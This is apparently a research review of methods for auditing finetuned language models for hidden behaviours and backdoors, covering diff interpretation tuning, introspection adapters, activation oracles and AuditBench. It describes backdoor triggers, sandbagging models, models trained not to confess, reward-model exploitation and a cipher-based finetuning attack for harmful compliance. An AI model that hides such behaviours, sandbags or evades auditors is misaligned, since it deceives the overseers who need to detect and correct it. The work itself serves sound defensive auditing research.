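| Zero-width space at random position | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 | 28% | 92% |

The largest drop, from 4.76 to 4.58, is small enough to be noise. If each group had 100 models, as in the main test, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Goel and colleagues conclude that the adapter has learned a more general mechanism and does not depend on the form of the training triggers.

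The rise in the 20-questions score complicates this. Without the trigger, o4-mini could still guess the topic, or something close to it, from ordinary answers for 28% of the models whose trigger is a randomly placed space, compared with 5% of the SEP-code models. The new models' topics are apparently less well hidden, perhaps because a single invisible character that can appear anywhere is harder to learn as a condition than a sentence at the start of the prompt. A model that partly shows its behaviour even without the trigger should be easier for an adapter to interpret, so the new format may have made the task easier in this way while making it harder in another.

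Such leaks cannot explain the whole result. In the random-position group, DIT scored 4 or 5 on 92% of models, while the 20 questions did so on 28%. Even if DIT succeeded on every leaky model, it identified topics that the questions did not reveal in at least 64% of the models. For the group with the space at the start, the figure is at least 80%.

But a topic can affect a model's activations without appearing in its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that finetuning on a narrow domain biases a model's activations strongly enough to reveal the domain. Goel and colleagues' KL training pulls the model's untriggered predictions back towards those of the base model but does not constrain the activations directly, so they could retain some trace of the topic that the 20 questions would miss. A useful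 check would be to train the zero-width-space models until they leaked no more than the SEP-code models and then apply the adapter again.

The researchers also didn't report how well the new models respond to their triggers. The SEP-code models scored 4.73 on the 20 questions with the trigger, which confirms that their backdoor works. Without the same figure for the zero-width-space models, it is unclear whether they learned to favour the topic only when the space is present, or always have a weak preference for it, which the space strengthens.

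The test changed the trigger but kept the kind of behaviour, the question and the base model from training. It covers a new surface format and position, but no semantic triggers, styles or tasks. A model that brings up basketball only when a user asks for help with spelling would be a harder case, because the trigger would depend on the meaning of the request.

Transfer to zero-width-space models improved steadily as Goel and colleagues increased the number of training diffs, with the total number of training steps fixed. They take this to suggest that more samples, more diversity or both would help further. The experiment varied only the number of diffs, so the improvement came from more topics behind the same kind of code, not from more kinds of trigger. On the original SEP-code test, the score rose from 2.32 with 36 diffs to 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, then levelled off.

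### Whether the adapter imitates the trigger

When the researchers presented the work online, a commenter noted that the training triggers were all alike and suspected that the adapter first imitates the trigger, then makes the model name whatever concept this brings up. The commenter worried that the method would work much less well if any word could be a trigger, because no single imitation would suit every model. One of the researchers replied that they had a fairly similar intuition, that the adapter elicits the concept and then puts it in the right form. The researcher expected that transfer to more diverse triggers would probably need more diverse training data, and said that how to cover the rarest triggers and behaviours was an open question.

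The simplest version of the hypothesis is that the adapter produces the same activations as a SEP code at the start of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the results. Each model responds only to its own three digits, but the same adapter is used for all of them. An adapter trained to report the digits did no better than chance, so there is little evidence that the adapter can determine which code's activations to produce. 'SEP code' activations also should have no effect on a model that responds only to a zero-width space.

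A broader version fits the results better: the adapter could produce the internal state that normally follows once a model has recognised its trigger, whatever the trigger was. Iwahana and colleagues found that triggers of different formats changed the activations in similar ways from the middle layers onward. This makes the broader version plausible for backdoors that share a behaviour and training recipe, as those in Goel and colleagues' models do.

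A small example shows how one adapter could draw different topics out of different models. Suppose two models have these rank-1 updates at the same layer, each of which adds B multiplied by A·x to the output:

- Model 1: A = (2, −1, 0), B = (1, 0, 2), where B points towards basketball
- Model 2: A = (2, 0, 1), B = (0, 3, 0), where B points towards jazz

For the input x = (1, 2, −2), A·x is 0 in both models, so neither update has any effect. If the adapter, acting in an earlier layer, adds (1, 0, 0) to this input, A·x becomes 2 in both models. The first update then adds (2, 0, 4), which points towards basketball, and the second adds (0, 6, 0), which points towards jazz. The adapter makes the same change in both cases, so the difference in topic comes from the weight diffs.

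This works because both versions of A respond to the first number in the input. A third model with A = (0, 1, 1) would not react, since A·x is 0 before and after the change. If DIT works in this way, the range of backdoors it can handle depends on how many share a feature the adapter can act on. It could succeed on every model made with one recipe and fail on a model whose backdoor responds to a different direction, and its scores on the first group would not predict that failure.

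Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT mainly interprets weights or activations. They mapped the size of the weight diffs and the adapter across layers, and found both more active in the second half of the network. The pattern varied between diffs, which they take as a sign that the adapter does not simply copy the answer from one fixed location. The maps are consistent with an adapter that acts after the model recognises the trigger, but they show only the size of the changes, not their function.

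### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Models with two hidden topics would test the simplest version of the hypothesis. Researchers could put one topic behind a SEP code and another behind a zero-width space in the same model, and swap the assignment across models so that neither topic had an advantage. They would first check that both triggers worked equally well and that neither topic leaked. An adapter that imitates SEP codes should mostly name the topic behind the code. If it named both topics equally often, the form of the trigger would not be affecting its answers. Because both topics are in one model, a difference in leakage between models could not explain the result.

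If the rates were equal, the adapter might be activating the backdoor by some general route, or it might be detecting a trace of the topic without activating the backdoor. To tell these apart, researchers could apply the adapter and ask ordinary questions without the trigger, such as whether language models are smart. If the adapter activates the backdoor, the answers should refer to the hidden topic. Applying the adapter to the base model as a control would show what the adapter adds by itself. The adapter learned to answer only one question, so it may have little effect on the model's other answers, and a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

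A third experiment would damage trigger recognition directly. Researchers could remove parts of a weight diff, for example in the early layers, until the real trigger no longer worked, and then apply the adapter. If the adapter still named the topic, it would not need the part of the model that recognises the trigger. The second and third experiments need no new backdoored models, because researchers can download the weight diffs and adapters from Diff Interpretation Tuning, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

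Comparing the adapter's effect on the activations with the trigger's effect would be less conclusive. The same researcher said that in an early experiment the team trained soft prompts (sequences of vectors used in place of words) to make the base model behave like a finetuned one. The soft prompts reproduced the behaviour closely but did not resemble the trigger. An adapter could likewise have the same effect as a trigger without resembling one.

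A method that never runs the suspect model cannot imitate its trigger, so it would be a useful comparison. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA adapters from their weights alone. Different pairs of matrices can describe the same update (doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged), so W2T uses two matrix decompositions to convert every pair to one standard form, then trains a model on that form. If a classifier of this kind could identify the hidden topics in Goel and colleagues' diffs, the topics would be recoverable from the weights without running the model. Direct reading would then be possible in principle, though this would not prove that DIT works that way.

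Yoshida and colleagues' Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) lies between the two approaches. It runs the model, but receives the outputs of the base weights and the finetuning update as separate inputs at each layer. A normalisation step rescales the update's output to a standard size before the adapter uses it. For a rank-1 diff, that output is B multiplied by A·x, so normalisation removes the effect of A·x's size and leaves the direction of B, up to sign. In principle, DAIA could therefore receive information about the hidden topic even when the trigger is absent and the update is almost inactive.

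So far the evidence for DAIA comes from a different task. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 finetuned models from Hugging Face and trained adapters to report whether each had become safer or riskier in 13 categories. DAIA did better on average than a standard adapter, including on unseen models and categories. The researchers also copied activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones changed the verdict. The verdict depended mainly on what the base weights computed in late layers, though the adapter's own output mattered more in DAIA than in the standard design. This is consistent with the standard adapter prompting the model's existing machinery to produce the answer. However, judging whether a model is safer or riskier is far simpler than naming a topic, and adapters may do the two tasks differently.

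### Transfer to other ranks and to full finetuning

An attacker may not use a rank-1 LoRA, so Goel and colleagues applied the adapter to hidden-topic models with higher-rank updates. The average score varied little from rank 1 to rank 64, staying between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B and between 4.80 and 4.88 on Gemma3-4B.

Full finetuning, which has no low-rank limit, gave different results for the two models.

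| Method | Qwen3-4B, rank 1 | Qwen3-4B, full | Gemma3-4B, rank 1 | Gemma3-4B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIT | 4.76 | 2.75 | 4.82 | 4.58 |
| Direct question with trigger | 3.28 | 1.88 | 4.09 | 3.26 |
| 20 questions with trigger | 4.73 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.68 |

The fully finetuned Qwen models had learned their backdoors, since the 20 questions with the trigger still revealed the topic. DIT averaged 2.75, but 31% of its answers scored 5 and 43% scored 1, so on most models it either found the topic or missed it entirely.

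A larger adapter would probably not solve this. Across adapter ranks from 1 to 128, the score on fully finetuned models rose slightly up to rank 16 and then levelled off. The full finetunes were also trained at a learning rate 100 times lower than the LoRA ones, so their backdoors may differ for reasons other than rank.

The direct question with the trigger also scored worse on fully finetuned models, and the score fell lower in Qwen than in Gemma, almost to the bottom of the scale. One would expect this if DIT relied on activating the backdoor while the model answers that question. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from just two base models.

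### From hidden topics to news stories

DIT transferred much less well to a different kind of finetuning. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues finetuned each model on 100 short news stories that shared one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver. The stories spread the headline's content over many sentences, never stating it in one. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 such models, had to answer the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Having o4-mini summarise a story written by the finetuned model scored 3.65 and 4.11.

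The researchers then tested each adapter on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 4.76 on hidden topics but 1.25 on news stories. The news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, compared with 1.21 for the direct question without an adapter. The swapped adapters did just as poorly on Gemma3-4B.

The difference in answer format does not explain this. Each adapter answered its own question, and o4-mini then rewrote the answer as a topic or a headline. If the topic adapter had said "dragon boat racing", the rewritten headline would probably have earned at least a 2 for a related point, but 84% of its answers scored 1. Rank does not explain it either, because the news models used rank-8 updates and the topic adapter scored 4.67 on hidden-topic models of that rank. A simple request for a story also brought out most of the information, so it was not well hidden.

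Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to training data with too few examples and too little variety. Another explanation could also be that the adapter acts on something hidden-topic models have in common. The news models had no trigger and no examples that taught them to hold back the behaviour, so the adapter may have had nothing to act on. The experiment changed the behaviour, the training recipe and the presence of a trigger at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Further tests could change only the behaviour, using models that tell a particular news story only after a SEP code, or remove only the trigger, using models that always bring up their favourite topic.

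Because the adapter fails on news stories, an auditor can put only limited trust in a clean report from it. The topic adapter answers whether or not the model has a hidden topic, and its answer doesn't indicate whether the finetune is outside what the adapter learned to describe. Shenoy and colleagues built on DIT with larger models and a much more varied set of behaviours, and report considerably broader transfer.

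## How diversity in the training data affects transfer

Goel and colleagues trained each adapter on one kind of hidden information, and it failed on the other kind. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters use the same basic method, but their training data spans eight categories of behaviour, and they work on many models unlike those in the training set. They also used a much larger base model and an additional training stage, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. A collection of models can also be varied in some respects but not others. For example, it can include many behaviours but few trigger formats, or many of both but only one way of training them into the models.

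### Why variety should help

An adapter's training loss depends only on its answers for the training models. If those models all have the same trigger format, a shortcut that works only for that format can reach the same loss as a method that works for any backdoor, so the training data don't favour the general method.

The earlier example with rank-1 updates, extended to a fourth model, shows how this can happen. An update draws out its model's hidden topic only if A·x is positive, and for the input x = (1, 2, −2), A·x is 0 in all four models. The last two columns show A·x after an adapter in an earlier layer adds something to that input.

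| Model | Trigger | A | Adapter adds (1, 0, 0) | Adapter adds (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | (2, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Code | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Style | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Topic | (−2, 2, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Both additions elicit the topic from the two models with code triggers. Training on those two models alone could produce either adapter, and (1, 0, 0) would look slightly better because model 1 responds to it more strongly. If the training data also include model 3, only (1, 1, 0) works for every model.

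That adapter would still fail on model 4. Diverse training data eliminates a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on at least one training model. For example, if one team made all the models with the same recipe, a shortcut that depends on the recipe could work on all of them, no matter how many trigger formats they included.

### The introspection adapter's training data

Shenoy and colleagues finetuned 682 models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, about a seventh as many as Goel and colleagues made for their main experiment. The models fall into eight categories.

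| Category | Models | Example | When the behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces spelling errors | When the trigger is present |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Gets maths questions wrong | Unless the prompt contains a password |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence | On any prompt or for one task, often alongside harmless habits |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools | On any prompt |
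| Rare quirks | 100 | Adds made-up times of day | In 6% to 15% of training examples |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home | In one kind of decision |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks | When the subject comes up |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a careful medical expert | When the subject comes up |

The backdoor category mixes semantic triggers, such as a request to fix spelling, with surface triggers, such as a prompt that begins with "Hello!" or contains an odd string. Only 148 of the 682 models in the collection have such a trigger, even counting the sandbaggers and the 20 obscured-malign models whose behaviour depends on a task.

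Without the negative examples in the backdoor datasets, a model might respond to any odd string. An adapter could then expose the behaviour just by making the prompt look odd. Shenoy and colleagues list these examples among several controls against incidental clues. They also rewrote the answers in the heuristic category to remove any mention of the rule, and mixed ordinary chat into some of the datasets.

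The first stage of training follows DIT, except that the questions vary. Each question is about unusual characteristics, harmful tendencies, or behaviours that appear only on specific prompts. The correct answer is a first-person sentence, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

The second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. To create the pairs, the researchers apply the adapter to the roughly 10% of models left out of the first stage, and a judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. The preferred answer must score at least 7 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. Other pairs match the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour.

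If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where p₀ is an answer's probability after the first stage, p is its current probability, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the accurate answer and halves that of the invented one, the bracket becomes 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22.

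### AuditBench and the investigator agent

To test transfer, the researchers needed models unlike those in the training set but made from the same base model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide 56 of these in *AuditBench*, a benchmark for methods that look for hidden behaviours. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety.

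Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how they learned to hide it. Two learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which a model behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers with the confessions removed or by using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions.

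An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and could use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. However, a revised version of AuditBench gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied openings and the suspect model continues them as raw text, without the usual chat format. A difference of one percentage point is too small to rank the two tools, and text completion does not require training hundreds of model organisms.

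Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor who did not know the answer would have to work out which descriptions were correct.

AuditBench tests transfer to new behaviours and new training methods, but it provides little evidence about surface triggers because none of its behaviours depends on a fixed code or an invisible character. A few depend on the meaning of the input. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

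### Variety, quantity and model size

Shenoy and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five and seven categories. Each result for one, three or five categories is the average of seven adapters trained on different combinations. On held-out behaviours from the training distribution, the verbalization rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

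The first result may partly reflect how many of the test categories appeared in training. If the held-out set included all seven categories each time, an adapter trained on one category was tested on six unfamiliar ones, and each additional training category reduced that number. There would still have to be some transfer between categories, because an adapter that scored 64.4% on its own category and nothing on the other six would average only about 9%. The AuditBench result is a better measure of transfer to new kinds of model, and the benefit was much smaller there.

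Each additional category also brought more models, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A second experiment, with all eight categories on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, suggests that quantity matters less. Using only 40% of the behaviours in each category, or about 270 models in total, preserved most of the performance on held-out behaviours and all of it on AuditBench. In a similar test on Qwen3-14B, cutting the training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the verbalization rate by only 6%.

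Small datasets may be enough because the adapter has little to learn. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer raised the verbalization rate to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The researchers also decoded the intermediate activations of a model with a quirk about safety warnings, and found words related to the quirk even without an adapter. They conclude that the adapter mainly draws out information that the model already represents. But this quirk had no trigger, so it could be active on any prompt. When a backdoor's trigger is absent, the model may represent much less information about the backdoor for an adapter to draw out.

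Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important difference between their work and DIT. With five categories and no DPO, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the increase was not simply due to larger models being more willing to describe themselves. This experiment tested only held-out behaviours from the training distribution, so it does not directly show that size improves transfer to unfamiliar kinds of model. However, adapters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored well above 10% on AuditBench.

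DPO also raised the verbalization rate in a comparison of two Llama adapters trained on the same seven categories, one with DPO and one without. The rate increased on held-out behaviours and on AuditBench, with a larger increase on AuditBench.

Adding a category of training data can also make an adapter worse. The researchers trained Llama adapters on every combination of seven of the eight categories, without DPO. On AuditBench models with misaligned behaviours, the average verbalization rate was 40.5% without the benign roleplay category and 25.6% with it. The researchers suggest that training on so many models with the same kind of helpful behaviour discourages the adapter from reporting anything harmful. However, only one combination leaves out benign roleplay, so the 40.5% figure seems to come from a single adapter. The researchers also note that results vary considerably between training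 runs.

If their explanation is right, the models within each category are too alike. They propose using more categories with fewer models in each, or mixing harmful and harmless behaviours within a category. They found no consistent improvement beyond six categories. The seven-category adapter did better on some unfamiliar models and worse on others, so the number of categories alone is a poor predictor of how well an adapter will transfer.

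### False reports

Introspection adapters have a high false positive rate. They tend to make a model report behaviours from the training data even when it has none of them, especially if it is the unmodified base model. One common false report is that the model downplays medical emergencies, which resembles the harmful roleplay examples. That report was the first of five predictions for a model that had actually learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher.

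The training data make such errors likely. Every category consists of models with a behaviour to report, so the adapter has no examples where the correct answer is "nothing unusual". DPO trains it to prefer a true description to a false one, but every pair still contains a behaviour to describe. A natural remedy would be to add ordinary finetunes, with answers that report no hidden behaviour.

The experiments on variety measured correct reports but not false ones, so they don't show whether a more varied training set makes false reports rarer or gives the adapter more behaviours to report by mistake. An auditor needs both measurements, because an adapter that mentions more behaviours will match the true one more often by chance.

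Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter to check descriptions by adding questions to the usual training set that stated a behaviour and asked whether the model had it. The adapter answered more than 90% of such questions correctly. An auditor could use it to check each report from the first adapter, though its usefulness would depend on how well it rejects plausible but wrong descriptions.

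### Behaviours, trigger formats and training methods

None of these experiments varies the trigger format alone. For example, adding the backdoor category introduces new triggers, but also new behaviours, more models and a different mix of positive and negative examples.

| What could vary | Range in the training data | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hundreds of behaviours in eight categories | More categories help, but other things change with them |
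| Trigger format | Tasks, phrases, odd strings and passwords | No separate test |
| Training method | Supervised finetuning with LoRA adapters | No separate test, but some transfer to other methods |

The existing backdoor models would not allow a clean comparison, because Shenoy and colleagues chose a behaviour related to the trigger for about half of the surface triggers, so format and behaviour vary together. A cleaner experiment would give the same 100 behaviours to two sets of models. One set would use only codes as triggers, and the other would divide the behaviours among codes, invisible characters, phrases and tasks. Training one adapter on each set and testing both on models with style triggers would then show the effect of trigger variety, since the behaviours and the number of models would be the same in both sets.

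The evidence on training methods is more encouraging, because an adapter can transfer to methods absent from its training data. Besides AuditBench, the researchers tested an adapter on a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The model had learned 52 related behaviours through a combination of synthetic documents, demonstrations and DPO, whereas the adapter had been trained only on LoRA finetunes that learned from examples. The model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. They never stated the aim behind the behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. It is unknown whether including the other model's training methods in the adapter's training data would improve its results.

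Variety in training methods also matters for testing. Across the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tried, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the simpler training against confession, but 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group and lowered it on the second. A team that tested such a tool only on the first group would overestimate how useful it is.

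### Activation oracles and cheaper variety

Every training example for an interpreter adapter requires a finetuned model, so a varied training set is hard to build. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They generated the training data by running unmodified models on text, so they did not need to finetune any model organisms.

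To use an oracle, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and copies some of its activations. The oracle's own prompt contains a placeholder for each copied activation v, followed by a question. After the second layer, the method changes the oracle's activation h at the placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives v the same length as h before adding it. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

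The training mixture had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden instruction that the model was following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words before or after the copied activations, and examples of this kind can be made from any collection of text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

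Karvonen and colleagues partly separated the effect of variety from that of quantity by training one oracle on 400,000 examples of the first two kinds and another on 400,000 examples of all three, with 60% from the prediction task. The second oracle did better on most tests, and one trained on the full million examples did better still. The comparison between the two smaller oracles is cleaner than the category experiment for introspection adapters because the number of examples stayed fixed. But it tested the addition of only one kind of task, on one model, and the improvement may come from the prediction task itself rather than from variety.

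The oracles transferred to finetuned models even though their training included no such models. In one test, models gave clues about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined model internals. In another test, models learned facts about fictional people through finetuning, and the oracle answered questions about each person using only activations from a sentence that gave the person's name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy with the full mixture reached 35%, but smaller mixtures did about as well on that model.

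In an online discussion, one of the researchers attributed the oracles' wider transfer to a larger and more varied training set than DIT's, and noted that text is far easier to collect than finetuned models. Another, who was working on a follow-up to DIT, reported transfer between that of DIT and the oracles, and guessed that more diverse data was the main reason. Shenoy and colleagues later emphasised model size, so it is still uncertain how much data diversity matters relative to model size.

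Oracles compare less favourably on backdoors. An oracle can report only what is present in the activations it receives, and the same researcher acknowledged that it would probably miss a rare behaviour that was absent from them. This was not a problem with the secret-word models, because the prompts asked about the secret and so made it relevant. On AuditBench, where the oracle received activations from 50 generic prompts, no internals-based tool scored above 44%, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Variety in the training text does not compensate for prompts that fail to activate the hidden behaviour.

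The kind of question also matters. An oracle can often answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation and reasoning from it, a shortcut called text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make this shortcut less useful. They split each sample of a model's reasoning into two parts and had another language model write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

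Replacing the original questions about hidden instructions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change to their method. Switching the prediction task from general web text to the model's own reasoning raised the score only to 0.274. The total amount of training was the same in each case, so making the shortcut harder to use improved the score more than changing the source of the text.

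Oracles also produce false reports. Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* and found them correct on 17% to 65% of samples. Repeated sampling can filter out some false reports. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. The filter would not remove an error that recurs in most samples, and an interpreter's most common false reports might recur that often.

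### Blind spots for information that never varies

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a finetuned model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on the usual questions, but with activations from one of these copies instead of the original model.

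The effect was clearest for models finetuned only on data that taught them to give helpful clues. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

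A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's finetuning from layers 18 to 23 also made the correct word more likely again. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle represents the word but has learned not to output it.

A lack of variety in the training data is a plausible explanation for this, though the experiments do not establish the cause. The finetuned model's secret word may leave a trace in all the training activations, but none of the training questions is about that word. A trace that is always present cannot help the oracle tell one answer from another, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. Training on activations from many models with different secret words would test this explanation.

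A similar effect appears in introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, one that favours Anthropic researchers and one that cheats on programming tests, and used each as the base model for a new collection of model organisms. Every training model therefore had the hidden behaviour, but the correct answers never included it. Adapters trained this way reported the two behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added only after the adapter's training.

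These results come from a few models, and Bersia and Gaintseva did not test backdoors. If the effect extends to backdoors, one already in the base model, such as one from pretraining, would be harder to report than the same backdoor added by later finetuning. More behaviours and trigger formats in the model organisms might not help, because every organism would inherit the original backdoor. The training data would need to include models without that backdoor, and a developer who does not know about it has no obvious way to make them.

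## Naming the trigger as well as the behaviour

An auditor who knows a backdoor's hidden behaviour but not its trigger can reject the model. The auditor also needs the trigger to reproduce the behaviour, filter out the inputs that cause it or search the training data for poisoned examples. Interpreter adapters often describe the behaviour correctly, but they have mostly failed to name the trigger. Other methods can recover some triggers, but each works only for certain formats.

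### The attempt to report SEP codes

Goel and colleagues tested whether an adapter could name the trigger by taking the weight diffs from their hidden-topic experiment and training new adapters to answer with the three-digit SEP code instead of the topic. On each of the five base models, the new adapter got 0 of 100 held-out codes right, although adapters trained on the same diffs had named most of the topics.

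With 1,000 possible codes, random guessing would get an average of 0.5 answers right in 500 attempts, so the adapters did no better than chance. The test can't rule out a slight ability, because an adapter with a success rate of 0.6%, six times chance, would get all 500 answers wrong about 5% of the time. The test counted only fully correct codes, and counting correct digits would be more sensitive. The 500 answers contain 1,500 digits, and about 150 would be right by chance, so an adapter that got 300 right would clearly have learned something about the trigger.

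The adapters may also have memorised their training data. An adapter could reach a low training loss by recognising each of the 4,660 training diffs and recalling its code, which would not help with a new model. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found this kind of memorisation in adapters they tested on AuditBench. The training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while performance on the test models peaked early and then declined slightly. To reduce memorisation, they also trained on weighted averages of pairs of finetuned models, with answers that combined the two descriptions. This raised the verbalization rate on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points and improved topic scores on hidden-topic models like Goel and colleagues'. They asked those models only for the topic, so it is still unknown whether less memorisation would help an adapter report the code.

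### Whether a trigger is like a hash

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour. They compare a backdoored model to a short program that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value. The hash is a fixed-length number that is easy to compute from the input but impractical to reverse. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can return "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so requires guesswork. They describe this explanation as partly speculative.

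Guessing the input gets harder as the number of possible inputs grows. If the input must be a three-digit code, a computer can hash all 1,000 codes in a fraction of a second. An auditor who knew the format of the SEP codes could search them almost as simply, by putting each code before a few questions and comparing the finetuned model's predictions with the base model's. Goel and colleagues trained their models to predict much as the base model does after a wrong code, so the right code should produce a noticeable difference. An auditor who didn't know the format would have far too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers alone.

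Language models also differ from hash functions in how they respond to near misses. Changing one character of an input changes its whole hash, so a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and some of their models responded to different triggers with a similar meaning. A search can build on such partial successes, though it would probably find fewer of them in the SEP-code models, because their training included wrong codes. An attacker could try to build in a check that is hard to reverse, but nothing in ordinary finetuning favours learning one.

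The number of codes therefore does not explain the adapters' failure. They may fail instead because the topic is easier to see in the activations than the code is. Take the earlier rank-1 update with A = (2, −1, 0) and B = (1, 0, 2), where A determines which inputs the update responds to and B determines what it adds. For the input x = (1, 0, 0), A·x is 2 and the update adds (2, 0, 4). This reveals the direction of B, which points towards the topic. It reveals much less about A, because an update with A = (2, 5, 7) and the same B would add the same vector. Recovering all of A would take three different inputs, and a real model's A has thousands of entries.

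An adapter might need to test only a few directions, such as those for ten digits in three positions. It could also use the different tokens of a prompt as separate tests, but would have to learn to combine the results. Goel and colleagues suggest letting models reason at length before they answer. An adapter that could write out candidate codes might detect when one changed the model's state, though the models had learned to respond to codes only at the start of a user's prompt.

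Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test with one-digit codes, which have only ten possible values. If the adapter still did no better than chance, the size of the search space could not be the problem.

### Ciphers and sandbagging

Introspection adapters get more training in naming triggers, because Shenoy and colleagues trained theirs on answers that often include the trigger, such as a request to fix spelling. Their main measure doesn't show how well the adapters name triggers, since the judge accepts answers that leave the trigger out. Two tests on models with unfamiliar triggers are more informative.

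One test used nine models that comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Shenoy and colleagues made them with an attack that Halawi and colleagues devised in 2024. In the first stage, a model learns the cipher from 20,000 harmless questions and answers. In the second, it learns from 317 enciphered harmful requests and answers. The finished model behaves normally on plain text, and anyone who inspects its training data sees only harmless or unreadable examples. The trigger is the encoding, which was absent from the adapter's training data.

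The researchers applied the adapter, asked each model a fixed set of questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense the answers into five predictions. At least one prediction matched the behaviour in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%), and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The adapter's output described the consequence of the attack but never mentioned a cipher. To interpret the success rate, readers would also need to know how often the same procedure produces this claim for models that refuse harmful requests normally.

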